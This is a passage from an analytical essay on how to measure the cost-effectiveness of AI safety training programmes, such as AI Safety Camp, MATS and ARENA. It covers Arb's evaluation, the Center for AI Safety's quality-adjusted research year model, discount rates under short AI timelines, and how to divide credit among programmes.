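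The argument about ceilings is weak because a ceiling matters only to a field that is close to it, and this field is small. When four factors multiply, a 10% rise in any of them raises output by 10%. The argument from the camp's length is better, but the count still leaves out acceleration. Kidd objected to this in the comments, writing that acceleration accounts for much of MATS's value. One of the camp's organisers agreed with Kidd about what MATS fellows would otherwise have done, but said the same was not true of the camp's participants.

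The evaluators surveyed participants from every camp and received 24 replies, about 10% of all participants. People with strong feelings about a programme are the most likely to answer a survey about it, so the evaluators also looked up the careers of 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. All three camps had run online, and enough time had passed for careers to develop.

### Several rates from the same alumni

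The evaluators looked up the careers of 101 people and found that 48 had published something on AI or AI safety. For 21 of them (20.8% of the 101), the first such publication came after the camp. This count excludes the camp project and anything that grew out of it. It is an optimistic estimate of the camp's effect because it includes everyone who began publishing later, whether or not the camp was the reason.

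To get a stricter figure, the evaluators removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, or 7.9%, who had plausibly changed course after the camp.

In the survey, 4 of the 24 respondents (16.7%) called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Seventeen of the 24 were working on AI safety or had a side project in it. The share credited to the camp is therefore 71% if it includes everyone now involved, 50% if it includes everyone the camp influenced, and 17% if it includes only those who called the camp pivotal.

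If none of the people who did not reply to the survey changed course because of the camp, the rate is 4 out of 249 participants, or 1.6%. This is almost certainly too low, because the career search found eight plausible cases in three camps, which would be 3.2% of the 249 even if nobody from any other camp had changed course. A rate of 5% to 10% seems plausible, since it requires the camp to have been pivotal for about 4% to 9% of those who did not reply, compared with 17% of those who did.

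Holton and Yagudin settled on 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence. The counts behind this estimate are small. Assuming the 101 people are a random sample, 8 out of 101 gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%, which doesn't account for doubt about whether the eight belong in the count. The evaluators also mention five pivotal respondents in one passage but use four in the calculation. Using five would raise the survey rate from 16.7% to 20.8%.

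### From a rate to a price

To convert the rate into a cost, the evaluators used the camp's proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year and assumed 100 participants, excluding project leads. In *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, the organisers itemised the spending. The cheap version, at $58,000, covered two organisers at $7,000 a month each for four months, plus $2,000 for software. The full version, at $313,000, covered three organisers for six months and added $185,000 in stipends for an expected 40 project leads and 120 team members.

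The table shows each budget divided by the number of additional researchers that 100 participants would produce. The rows for 5% and 10% are the evaluators' own, and the others apply the same division to the rates they found but did not use.

| Basis for the rate | Rate | At $60,000 a year | At $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published on AI or AI safety after the camp | 20.8% | $2,900 | $14,400 |
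| Called the camp pivotal, among those who replied | 16.7% | $3,600 | $18,000 |
| Evaluators' upper rate | 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| First published after the camp, with no earlier research experience | 7.9% | $7,600 | $37,900 |
| Evaluators' lower rate | 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| Called the camp pivotal, among all 249 participants | 1.6% | $37,400 | $186,800 |

The highest cost per person is about 65 times the lowest. The budget accounts for a factor of five, and the choice of whom to count accounts for a factor of 13.

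The headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 combines the cheaper budget with the 5% rate at its lower end and the more expensive budget with the 10% rate at its upper end. That would make sense if stipends and extra staff doubled the share of participants who become researchers, which the evaluators did not test. If the rate is the same at either budget, the range is $6,000 to $60,000, which are the evaluators' own extremes.

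The organisers do not seem to think stipends make much difference. Linda Linsefors, who ran the camp with Remmelt Ellen, agreed with a commenter on Ellen's *We don't want to post again* in January 2025 that stipends probably bring not much more than 20% of the value. They would make up 76% of the fully funded budget for the next edition. On those figures, a camp with stipends would achieve about a quarter more than one without, at roughly four times the cost. A donor who wants the most new researchers per dollar should fund the organisers first, and the camp does rank stipends last.

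Another difficulty is that the estimate combines planned budgets for future camps with rates from past ones. Actual spending is hard to reconstruct, but Ellen, in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, recalled that the camp received $85,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund and $35,000 from another funder in 2021. If the 101 people were nearly everyone who attended the three camps, an average camp had about 34 participants and produced between two and three of the eight researchers. If the $120,000 paid for one such camp, each additional researcher cost about $45,000, well above the headline estimate.

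The ninth camp, in early 2024, was much larger and cheaper per head. It had 159 participants and two staff, according to *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. The organisers worked as volunteers and had $99,000 left for stipends. Paying the organisers at the rate in the cheap budget would have added $56,000, for a total of $155,000. If 5% to 10% of the 130 participants who were not project leads became additional researchers, the cost would be about $12,000 to $24,000 each. This is within the headline range, but it assumes that a camp of 130 changes as many careers per head as camps of 34 did.

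### Publications as a marker

Publications are public, so the evaluators could check 101 careers without relying on anyone's memory or cooperation. But a publication record is only a rough guide to whether someone joined AI safety because of the camp.

The estimate can give the camp too much credit. It counts AI papers even if they have nothing to do with safety, and many people who attend a research camp are at the age when researchers first publish. Filtering out participants with research experience helps a little, but a student with no publications may have decided on a safety career long before applying. Holton and Yagudin list this problem first among their caveats, because the camp draws people who are already interested in AI safety.

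The same filter can also undercount the camp's effect. An experienced machine-learning researcher who switched to safety because of the camp would be a valuable recruit, but the stricter count excludes that person. Any count based on publications also misses participants who go into policy, engineering or management and never publish. Marcel Mir joined the ninth camp after a law degree and helped design a way for companies to meet the EU AI Act's transparency rules on training data. A year later, Mir was about to start at the Center for Democracy and Technology in Brussels and credited the camp for the move into AI governance.

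The estimate also excludes work that grew out of camp projects, so it misses later output from the most successful teams, which are the ones that carry on. Lucius Bushnaq's team at the sixth camp received a follow-on grant of about $125,000, and Bushnaq wrote that research from the camp still influenced work at the safety organisation Apollo Research. Bushnaq doubted that any other formal programme could have served the same purpose. The eighth camp produced AI Standards Lab, which *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp* gives as its favourite example of a team that kept going. Ariel Gil, who works there, guessed that getting a full-time job in the field would have taken at least a year longer without the camp.

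Advocacy makes the mismatch larger. Some of the teams in *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* ran experiments on language models, but others planned how to expand the PauseAI movement or handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months. About five of the camp's 32 projects in 2025 involved advocacy. A participant who becomes a campaigner adds to the camp's costs but does not count as an additional researcher, no matter how much the camp changed that person's plans. The cost per additional researcher is therefore an overestimate for donors who value campaigning. Donors who oppose it have a reason to trust the figure but may dislike some of the work they would fund.

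### A study the camp commissioned

The camp commissioned the evaluation, and the evaluators also declared personal conflicts of interest. Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, took part in the camp and have friends in its community. Holton investigated independently, but Yagudin, Leech and the organisers could comment on the draft before publication.

Leech also answered the survey. The evaluators name Leech, then a doctoral student in AI at the University of Bristol, as typical of the respondents who called the camp pivotal. Without Leech's reply, the survey rate would fall from 4 out of 24 (17%) to 3 out of 23 (13%). The headline estimate would barely change, because it relies mainly on the career search.

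The career search has its own weakness, because the evaluators had to judge who had "plausibly" changed course. Each of the eight people they counted adds about a percentage point to the rate, so rejecting three would lower the central estimate from 7.9% to 5%. Still, the evaluators do not seem to have been simply looking for good news. They published the 1.6% figure alongside the others, and Holton had expected to find that virtually every participant was already on the way into the field.

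In the comments, one of the organisers wrote that a second report would deal with people who had attended several programmes by asking them how much each had mattered. Arb does not appear to have published it. In January 2025, a commenter asked about stipends and about what the camp's participants would have done otherwise. Linsefors replied only to the question about stipends.

### The camps since the study

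The camp has changed since the three editions whose alumni the evaluators looked up, and project leads now choose both the projects and the teams. The tenth edition drew 405 applications, 65% more than the year before, for its 32 projects. *AI Safety Camp 11*, the announcement of the edition that ran from January to April 2026, lists a project to start a YouTube channel of short videos. Holton agreed in the comments that combining different camps was a problem and suggested repeating the analysis on a single large camp.

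Costs have stayed within the range the evaluators used. For its 12th edition, AI Safety Camp asked for $126,000 to cover organisers' pay and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing, or $180,000 with a reserve for longer-term planning. At 100 participants and the old conversion rate, $126,000 would be $12,600 to $25,200 per additional researcher.

The doubtful part of the estimate is the old conversion rate. In 2020 there were few other ways into AI safety, so someone who entered through the camp might well have had no alternative. Ellen acknowledged in early 2025 that the camp was no longer the only programme of its kind. More participants could now join an online fellowship instead, so the share who are additional has probably fallen, though nobody has measured it.

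The jobs that alumni have taken are a rough check on the estimate that 5% to 10% of participants are additional researchers. By early 2025, the organisers knew of 43 such jobs in the field. The first eight camps had 251 participants and the ninth had 159, so about 10% of the 410 had a known job in the field, or a little more if some people attended twice. For the estimate to hold, the camp would have to be responsible for between half and nearly all of those jobs, unless the list misses many people. The list omits doctoral students and independent researchers, and participants from the ninth camp had had less than a year to find work.

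More recent evidence is anecdotal. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* mentions that projects helped some team members move to full-time safety work, but does not give a number. Tristan Williams, who led a project at a recent camp, reported that two team members went from being interested in AI safety to focusing on it. At least one said the project was a significant part of the reason. Williams had "no idea" what they would have done without it.

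### Training people or paying them

Holton and Yagudin compare the camp with paying people to do safety research. They distinguish between push and pull. A push helps someone complete a stage of a career, for example through teaching, a grant to study or help with applications. A pull rewards people who have already completed the stage, usually with a job, which gives others a reason to complete it.

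To estimate the cost of pulling someone into the field with a salary, the evaluators used the Long-Term Future Fund's grants database, where supporting a researcher cost about $80,000 a year. A graduate student costs government funders about $60,000 a year. Because salaries recur every year and the camp is paid for once, the evaluators concluded that pushing someone into the field through the camp is much cheaper than pulling them in.

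But the $80,000 salary also pays for a year of research, on top of any recruits it attracts, whereas the camp's $30,000 pays for training and a small project. Kidd called the comparison a false equivalence, because a donor cannot fund a good researcher whom nobody has trained. Kidd also pointed out that many MATS fellows had held or could have had well-paid industry jobs, but accepted stipends of $30 to $50 an hour because they wanted to work on AI safety. These people needed somewhere to learn rather than a higher salary.

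The fund's "upskilling" grants, which pay people to study or practise research, are a closer comparison because they are also a push. They cost $53,000 at an annual rate. Even when the evaluators generously assumed that every grant creates an additional researcher, the camp was cheaper at its headline price.

That result depends on each grant lasting a year. If a typical grant lasted six months, it would cost about $26,500, which is inside the camp's headline range. If only half of the six-month grants produced an additional researcher, the cost per additional researcher would be $53,000 again, and the camp would be cheaper in most of the table's rows but not at 5% with the full budget. The evaluators acknowledge that people who win such grants are often further along than people who join the camp, so the two may help people at different stages. The camp looks cheap as an introduction to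 research, but these figures cannot establish that it produces finished researchers more cheaply than grants do.

One former participant guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper than MATS. In the comments on the evaluation, Holton converted the camp's result into quality-adjusted research years, the unit used by the Center for AI Safety. This conversion requires further assumptions about how long recruits stay and what they do.

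### Who pays the salaries

The cost per additional researcher excludes the researcher's salary. Suppose the camp spends $30,000 to produce someone who then works for five years at $80,000 a year. If a university or company pays the salary, a donor to the camp gets five years of research for $30,000, or $6,000 a year. If the same donor also pays the salary, the total is $430,000, or $86,000 a year, and training accounts for about 7% of the total.

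In the second case, the new researcher competes with existing ones for the donor's money. Holton and Yagudin compare funding an existing researcher for a year, at about $80,000, with creating a new one for about $40,000, a figure above their own headline range. They first wrote that the benefit of supporting the new person depends on how much better that person's project is than the next most valuable one. A commenter pointed out that a strong new project displaces the weakest project the donor would otherwise have funded, and Holton agreed. The benefit is therefore the difference in value between the new researcher's work and work that only just deserves a grant. This can be large for an exceptional recruit but is close to zero for one who only just deserves a grant.

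So far, much of the money for work after the camp has come from donors who already fund AI safety. Ellen lists about $1.4 million in grants to projects that began at the camp. By my count, about $1.1 million of that came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund.

These grants went to projects, so they exclude the pay of alumni who joined companies or universities. But MATS had a similar pattern at the time. Kidd reported that 63% of its past fellows had applied for grants to continue as independent researchers and that 85% of those had succeeded, so about half of its fellows went straight from the programme to grants.

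Companies employ some of the camp's alumni, so their research costs donors nothing. Whether their work is a benefit depends on the employer. The evaluators assume that more safety research is good, and count a participant's move from Google to OpenAI's Superalignment team among the camp's successes, though the camp probably played a smaller part in that move. Ellen writes that the organisers consider jobs at OpenAI "net negative" and are seriously concerned about jobs at other companies trying to build general AI. By that standard, some of the researchers who cost donors nothing should not count as successes.

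The value of a new researcher also depends on whether the field is short of people or of money to pay them. Holton and Yagudin noted that many open questions in AI safety had no funded researcher working on them, which either shortage could explain. They wrote that if money is the limit, producing more researchers will not advance the field. Holton guessed that new researchers were still worth more than extra funding for established ones, partly because some would bring in money from governments and companies.

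A year later, Ellen thought the limits had shifted to salary funding and the management of organisations. Ellen argued for keeping the camp open because governments and other institutions might soon create many more safety jobs, and because restarting a closed programme would cost more than sustaining it. Coefficient Giving's budget has since grown faster than its capacity to investigate grants, which should make salaries easier to find for researchers it rates highly. This growth may help the camp's alumni less, because the camp deliberately supports unconventional projects that large funders have often passed over.

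## Counting research years instead of people

Among the eight people whose careers AI Safety Camp had plausibly changed, Holton and Yagudin thought Fabien Roger, who went on to Redwood Research, was typical, and Alex Mallen, who went on to EleutherAI, probably had the most impact. Each counts as one additional researcher, just as someone who published a single paper and left the field a year later would.

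Head counts miss many differences like this one. A recruit may become a professor with a dozen students or an engineer on someone else's project, work on a central safety problem or a marginal one, and stay for two years or thirty. Research from a student who finishes a doctorate eight years from now may come too late to be useful. Head counts also leave out acceleration, whether a programme saves someone a month or five years.

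These differences don't average out when a funder compares programmes, because each programme recruits a particular kind of person. A camp for high-school students and a workshop for professors could both report ten recruits, but the students' research would start about a decade later.

### The quality-adjusted research year

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that runs field-building programmes of its own, commissioned a set of models that count research years instead of people. The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of research, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, by someone who:

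- works as a research scientist;
- has average ability for the machine-learning research community;
- studies something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which is the problem of making AI models withstand inputs designed to fool them;
- is at the peak of their productivity;
- does all of the work now, not in later years;
- stays in the AI profession.

Work that departs from these conditions counts for more or less than one QARY. The Center defines the weights for role, ability and relevance as exchange rates. For example, engineers have a role weight of 0.1, which means the Center would trade ten hours of an engineer's research for one hour of a scientist's.

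The formula for one participant is:

QARYs = role weight × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

The integral covers the 60 years after the programme starts. Role weight and ability are outside it because the modellers hold them constant over a career. They calculate a programme's benefit by subtracting the total without the programme from the total with it. Dividing that difference by the cost in millions of dollars gives QARYs per $1 million.

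Their simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each student graduates in two years, retires 58 years after that, and has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. The programme would shift their research from a topic with a relevance of 0 to adversarial robustness, which has a relevance of 1. The example ignores discounting, drop-out and changes in productivity.

Each student is then worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs with the programme and nothing without it. Ten students produce 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million. (It is a coincidence that this matches the 58 years of work.)

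By head count, the same programme costs $1 million per additional researcher, because ten students with a 2% chance each yield an expected 0.2 additional researchers. The cost per research year is only about $17,000, because the example credits the programme with every year of a very long career.

### Four student programmes, step by step

The modellers then considered four real or typical programmes, replacing the simple assumptions one group at a time. The Atlas Fellowship, on a budget of $9 million, gave selected high-school students a scholarship and a ten-day residential programme, mostly on rationality with some AI safety. MLSS was the Center's own summer course in machine-learning safety for undergraduates, which it has since discontinued. The other two were a well-funded student group at a top university, with a budget of $350,000, and a $50,000 scheme that paid stipends to undergraduates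 who had found a safety research project.

The table shows QARYs per $1 million after each step.

| Assumptions added | Atlas | MLSS | Student group | Undergraduate stipends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 15 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
| Career paths and role weights | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
| Ability and relevance | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, staying in AI, discounting | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

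In the top row, every participant still counts as 1.16 QARYs, so the programmes differ only in spending per participant. This works out to nearly $80,000 for Atlas, $6,000 for MLSS and a little over $2,000 for each of the other two.

The next step replaces the flat 2% with each participant's chance of seriously pursuing safety research, entering a leading doctoral programme and getting a job at a strong research institution. It also applies the role weights of 1 for a scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or a doctoral student. After graduation, the average doctoral student has an expected weight of about 0.67. The chance of becoming a professor could account for most of that, since a 5% chance would contribute 0.5.

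Ability hardly changes the results, since the modellers gave most student participants an average ability between 0.9 and 1.1, though they gave doctoral students in the student group 1.5. Relevance has a much larger effect, raising Atlas's result almost ninefold and MLSS's less than fourfold. MLSS gains less because the modellers thought its course did little to change what students would later work on.

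The last step cuts every figure, by a factor of about 70 for Atlas, 50 for MLSS and the stipends, and 20 for the student group, mainly because the Center discounts future research. It values research a year from now 20% less than research today, research in two years 36% less, and so on. In the simple example, where the work starts in two years, that discount alone cuts the result from 58 to 2.9 QARYs per $1 million. The student group's figure falls least because some of its members are already doctoral students and will do research soon.

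The four programmes rank in the same order by cost per participant alone as they do in the full model, although the gap between the stipends and Atlas widens from about 37 times to 72. The quality adjustments therefore affected the ranking less than the size of the budgets did.

### Results for students and professionals

*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) applies the same model to three programmes for working researchers. The Trojan Detection Challenge was a prize competition on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in an AI model. The other two were a social and a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The modellers compared both sets of programmes with two baselines, in which a donor pays a very able scientist for one year, or a very able doctoral student for five, to study trojans instead of something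 irrelevant to safety.

| Programme, best value first | QARYs per $1 million | QARYs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | 29,000 | 150 | $5,200 |
| NeurIPS workshop | 3,300 | 360 | $110,000 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | 390 | 26 | $65,000 |
| Undergraduate stipends | 340 | 17 | $50,000 |
| Baseline: scientist for one year | 170 | 84 | $500,000 |
| Student group | 140 | 50 | $350,000 |
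| Baseline: doctoral student for five years | 35 | 8.7 | $250,000 |
| MLSS | 19 | 6.4 | $330,000 |
| Atlas Fellowship | 4.7 | 43 | $9 million |

The modellers gave the baseline scientist ten times average ability and rated trojans ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying these gives 100 QARYs for one year of work, which falls to 84 after discounting within the year and adjusting for slightly below-peak productivity. A scientist of average ability would produce 8.4 QARYs, or 17 per $1 million. The doctoral student has the same ability and topic but a role weight of 0.1 and about half of peak productivity, and the student's work is discounted over five years.

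The social scores so much higher because it cost about $15 per attendee and many attendees were professors, who have a weight of 10. The figure of 29,000 does not predict what $1 million would achieve, because spending that much would mean funding about 190 such socials. The modellers project that the benefit of a social grows more slowly with its budget than that of a workshop.

Two hypothetical variants show how much the design matters. Cutting $75,000 from the workshop's prize money would reduce its benefit by less than a third and double its cost-effectiveness, to 7,000. Changing the topic of the Trojan Detection Challenge to power aversion (AI systems that avoid seeking power) and cutting the prize fund by $15,000 would raise the benefit from 26 QARYs to 490. Nearly all of that gain comes from the Center rating power aversion at 100 and trojans at 10.

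### What the results depend on

Relevance is the most influential input and the hardest to check. A 10% chance of moving someone to a topic with a relevance of 100 is worth the same as a 1% chance of moving them to one with a relevance of 1,000, and researchers disagree about relevance by at least a factor of ten. The modellers acknowledge that two plausible views could produce results that differ by a factor of a thousand.

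The effects they assumed for professionals were also small. They judged that before the Trojan Detection Challenge, entrants spent half their research on trojans and half on topics with a relevance of 0.1, for an average relevance of 5.05. Afterwards the average was 5.15. Most of the programme's estimated benefit comes from this unmeasured 2% rise lasting for years.

The role weights matter most for programmes with many doctoral students. When the modellers widened or narrowed the gap between scientists and other roles by a factor of about three, only the student group's result moved by that much. The other student programmes' results changed less, and less still when the modellers varied labour costs, fixed costs and job prospects.

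The discount rate has the strongest effect on a comparison between students and professionals. The Center based its 20% rate on how research fields grow. The modellers reasoned that if interpretability had begun a year earlier, it might have 20% more researchers today, so early work is worth more because it attracts others. They thought 30% was also plausible. They acknowledged the contrary view that the most valuable safety research will come later because it needs more advanced AI systems to study.

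At a 20% annual discount rate, one research year today is worth six research years in eight years' time, about when a third-year undergraduate would finish a doctorate. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year would trade a research year today for less than a quarter of one in eight years' time. At a low enough discount rate, the undergraduate stipends beat even the social. The student group ranks first of the four student programmes at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones.

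### Where the numbers came from

Most inputs were guesses. The modellers wrote that most of their assumptions came second-hand from practitioners after a moment's thought, and that the modellers themselves then adjusted the numbers ad hoc to fit each other and the views of the Center's staff. The Atlas organisers were too busy to help, so the modellers leaned towards optimistic assumptions about Atlas. It still ranked last, which makes its low ranking one of the more reliable results.

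Some readers had trouble tracing the numbers. One asked which inputs came from staff opinion and which came from evidence the programmes had gathered, such as feedback surveys. Another looked in the published code for the baseline scientist's tenfold ability and found every ability setting equal to one. A third worked out that the code credited each attendee of the social with about half a QARY, which seemed a lot for one evening.

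The modellers replied that their estimates of what people worked on before and after an event came from practitioners' beliefs, and that in future they would rather survey participants. They argued that errors in these beliefs mattered little to the ranking, because the assumed effects on relevance differed only about twofold between programmes, while cost per participant differed about twentyfold. One critic answered that this holds only if the effects are in fact that similar, and that the ranking would reverse if a workshop changed a hundred times as many careers as a social event.

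The model also assigns no QARYs to people who work outside research, such as politicians, lobbyists and military officers, so a programme that sends people into government would score close to zero even if it succeeded. This is a sensible limit for a model of research programmes, but it makes QARYs a poor basis for choosing between research and policy training.

The model makes disagreements more specific than a head count does, because its inputs are listed. A funder who dislikes the result for Atlas has to dispute the cost per student, the discount rate or another of those inputs.

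### The AI Safety Camp estimate in research years

Holton tried the conversion in the comments under the Arb evaluation, assuming that each additional researcher costs $30,000 and does ten years of research that needs no further adjustment. On those assumptions, the camp would produce 333 QARYs per $1 million. The Center's nearest estimate is 340, for the undergraduate stipends. Holton thought the result was close to the Center's estimate for MLSS, but that estimate was 19.

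A commenter objected that ten discounted years were impossible. At 20% a year, even an endless career adds up to only five years of present research (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on). The Center would also count research engineers at a tenth of a scientist. Holton agreed and revised the figure:

| Step | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|
| Ten full years per researcher at $30,000 | 333 |
| Ten years discounted at 20%, worth about 4.5 | 150 |
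| Half become scientists, and the rest count for nothing | 75 |
| Research starts three years after the camp | about 38 |

Holton left the estimate at 75 but noted that a three-year delay would halve it. Two ordinary corrections had removed more than three quarters of the original estimate, and neither depended on whether the camp had changed anyone's plans.

The result is not comparable with the 170 for the baseline scientist, because Holton gave the camp's recruits average ability and a topic with a relevance of 1, while the baseline is ten times higher on each. With Holton's values, the baseline would score 1.7 per $1 million, and the camp would look more than 20 times better even with the three-year delay. But the camp's cost leaves out the recruits' pay, whereas the baseline's includes the scientist's. Adding ten years of salary at $80,000 to the $30,000 would lower the camp's score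 to about 2.7 before any delay, so most of its advantage comes from someone else paying the recruits.

### Programmes that mainly bring people in sooner

Kidd's objection to the Arb evaluation, that much of MATS's value is acceleration, depends on who applies. MATS recommends that applicants first take an introductory safety course, and most come through such courses or personal recommendations, so they have usually already decided to work in the field. Kidd thinks that without MATS they would apply for grants, move to a research hub and email senior researchers in the hope of a reply, and that many would still become safety researchers, but later.

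When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they might have done instead, allowing more than one answer, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% said a job at a technology company outside alignment. Those who named independent research would probably have entered the field without MATS, but those who named a technology job might not have.

In 2024, MATS also surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. 10% said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. If nobody gained more than a year and the other respondents gained nothing, the average gain was at most about two months.

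But 78% said their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS. This suggests conversion but doesn't establish it, because a researcher can miss out on a particular paper and still join the field. Some gains were much larger than two months. Jesse Hoogland, who co-founded the research organisation Timaeus, thought its research agenda would probably have existed anyway, but that MATS sped it up by more than a year.

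All of this is self-reported. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 training programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) and found that none had published a comparison group. She noted that 30% of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend, and argued that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. This weakens the case that MATS brings in people who would not otherwise have joined, but it is compatible with Kidd's view that MATS speeds them up.

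She proposed comparing applicants who just made the cut with those who just missed it, and checking who works full time on AI safety 18 months later. That check alone could not separate acceleration from conversion, because both would produce a gap between the groups, but further checks after three and five years could. If the rejected applicants caught up, the programme had mostly helped people start sooner, and if they never did, it had added researchers.

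### The price of a year gained

ARENA offers the clearest measure of time saved. The 29 participants in ARENA 7.0 estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them 9.4 weeks on average, compared with four taught weeks. Interpretability accounted for 3.2 of the 9.4 weeks, reinforcement learning for 3.0, and neural-network fundamentals and evaluations for 1.6 each. People are not especially good at such estimates. When ARENA asked participants at the end how well they had judged their own knowledge at the start, roughly equal numbers said they had overestimated it, underestimated it, or judged it about right.

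If the estimate is right, ARENA saved each person 5.4 weeks, or 0.11 of a 50-week working year. Its 2025 grant works out to roughly £9,700 ($12,000) per participant, or about $110,000 for each working year saved.

That assumes full-time study. An engineer who could study only ten hours a week would need about 38 weeks to cover the same 376 hours, so four weeks at ARENA would save that person about eight months. Each year gained would then cost under $20,000, before counting lost salary. The course is therefore much better value for people with jobs than for people with free time, provided they would have finished the material alone.

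Starting a researcher's career a year earlier is worth less than adding a career that would otherwise never have happened, and the discount rate determines how much less. At a 20% annual rate, a career that starts a year later is worth 80% as much, so starting it a year earlier is worth 20% of a new career. The table applies this to a MATS place costing $50,000, the safer guess for cohorts up to 2024.

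| How much sooner each fellow arrives | Cost per year gained | Share of an additional researcher | Cost per additional-researcher equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $200,000 | 5% | $920,000 |
| 6 months | $100,000 | 11% | $470,000 |
| 1 year | $50,000 | 20% | $250,000 |
| 2 years | $25,000 | 36% | $140,000 |

If MATS brings every fellow forward by six months, it does about as much good as if one fellow in ten were additional and the rest gained nothing. If one in ten is additional and the other nine arrive six months sooner, counting both effects lowers the cost per additional-researcher equivalent from $500,000 to about $260,000. Counting only the additional researchers would leave out almost half of the programme's effect.

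MATS's compute budgets have grown since, which raises these costs. One fellow wrote in *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* that a few people running reinforcement-learning experiments spent more than $40,000 on compute in three months. Some of that money pays for research that fellows complete during the programme, which the table doesn't count.

Acceleration and conversion are both worth less if people leave the field. In its call for applications to the ninth programme, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. If they had finished two years before the call on average, and all of them had started out in the field, about 10% left each year. Together with the 20% discount, this makes each year worth 28% less than the one before and reduces the value of an endless career from five present years to about three and a half.

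### Faster AI progress and the discount rate

The Center chose a rate of 20% in 2023 and noted that shorter timelines, meaning earlier arrival of AI that can do most intellectual work, would raise it. Many people in the field now expect such AI sooner than they did in 2023. A commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit suggested choosing one MATS cohort at random from among the best applicants. Kidd argued against this, partly because the median forecast leaves only a few years and every cohort matters.

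A forecast of when AI will do safety research better than people can be converted into a discount rate, assuming that human research has no value afterwards. Even odds of this happening within five years amount to a risk of about 13% a year. Multiplying the remaining 0.87 by the Center's 0.8 gives 0.70, so next year's research is worth 30% less than this year's, which is the higher rate the Center already thought plausible. With even odds by 2028, two years from now, the yearly risk is 29% and the discount rate rises to about 43%.

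| Discount rate | Value of a research year eight years from now | Simple example, QARYs per $1 million | Share of an additional researcher for arriving a year sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 58 | 2% |
| 20% | 0.17 | 2.9 | 20% |
| 30% | 0.06 | 1.4 | 30% |
| 40% | 0.02 | 0.7 | 40% |

A higher discount rate reduces the value of almost all training, especially programmes for beginners. At 40%, paying the baseline scientist for a year would still produce about 150 QARYs per $1 million, down from 170. Undergraduate stipends would fall from 340 to about 85, below the scientist's figure, if recipients start research in two years, as in the simple example. A higher rate also makes acceleration more valuable relative to conversion, which favours programmes like MATS that take people who are nearly ready.

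A commenter on Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, who expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028, drew the same conclusion and would already put less effort into recruiting beginners. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that most of the impact of people in AI safety does not come from their research, so counting research years misses most of what recruits do. They also argued that new people no longer need five years of experience to be useful, because AI models fill gaps in their skills.

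The second point could offset much of the effect of a higher discount rate. If AI tools cut the wait before a student's useful research from eight years to two, each research year would be worth nearly four times as much at a 20% discount rate and about 21 times as much at 40%. Nobody has measured whether the wait has shortened by close to that much, and the same tools may also take over some of junior researchers' work.

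Funders also don't know which forecast is right. The research organisation Forethought argues in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* that some work, such as developing a strong AI safety community in China, is worth more if advanced AI arrives later, and that researchers who prepare for an early arrival can move on to other problems if it doesn't happen. Averaging over the possibilities also gives later research years more value than applying the average discount rate would. Someone who gives even odds to discount rates of 20% and 40% should value a research year eight years away at the average of 0.17 and 0.02, which is about 0.09. That is equivalent to a single rate of 26%, below the 30% average, because the 20% scenario contributes nearly all of the value.

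## Dividing credit among programmes that trained the same person

A commenter on Holton and Yagudin's evaluation described becoming a safety researcher. They had just left a job and spent four months studying and working on an AI Safety Camp project. The project's mentors spent a lot of time in the online community of EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, so the commenter started going there too. That led to BlueDot Impact's introductory course, which the commenter took alongside the camp, and then to two rounds of MATS. When they commented, they had done about a year of independent research and had funding for another eight and a half months.

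The camp, BlueDot, MATS and the funder can each correctly count this person as a success. Adding up the four counts would count one researcher four times, and treating one programme's cost per researcher as the full cost would leave out what the others spent.

### Adding up the claims

In the 1990s, separate groups at the World Health Organization estimated how many people each disease killed, and some groups counted the same deaths. Joey Savoie recounts in *Triple counting impact in EA* (2018) that a staff member added up the estimates for the four biggest killers in one poor country and got more than 100% of all deaths there.

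The same check works for AI safety training. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 BlueDot alumni have full-time AI safety roles. In its call for the summer 2026 programme, MATS counted 446 fellows so far and said that about 80% of its alumni, or roughly 350 people, work in AI safety or security. The two figures add up to about 1,350 people, but the usual estimate for the whole field in 2025 is about 1,100 full-time workers, some of whom came through other programmes or none.

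The estimate of 1,100 people working full time on AI safety comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. McAleese listed about 115 organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn and published work, and made an "intuitive guess" at the number for each. He estimated about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 400 in total in 2022.

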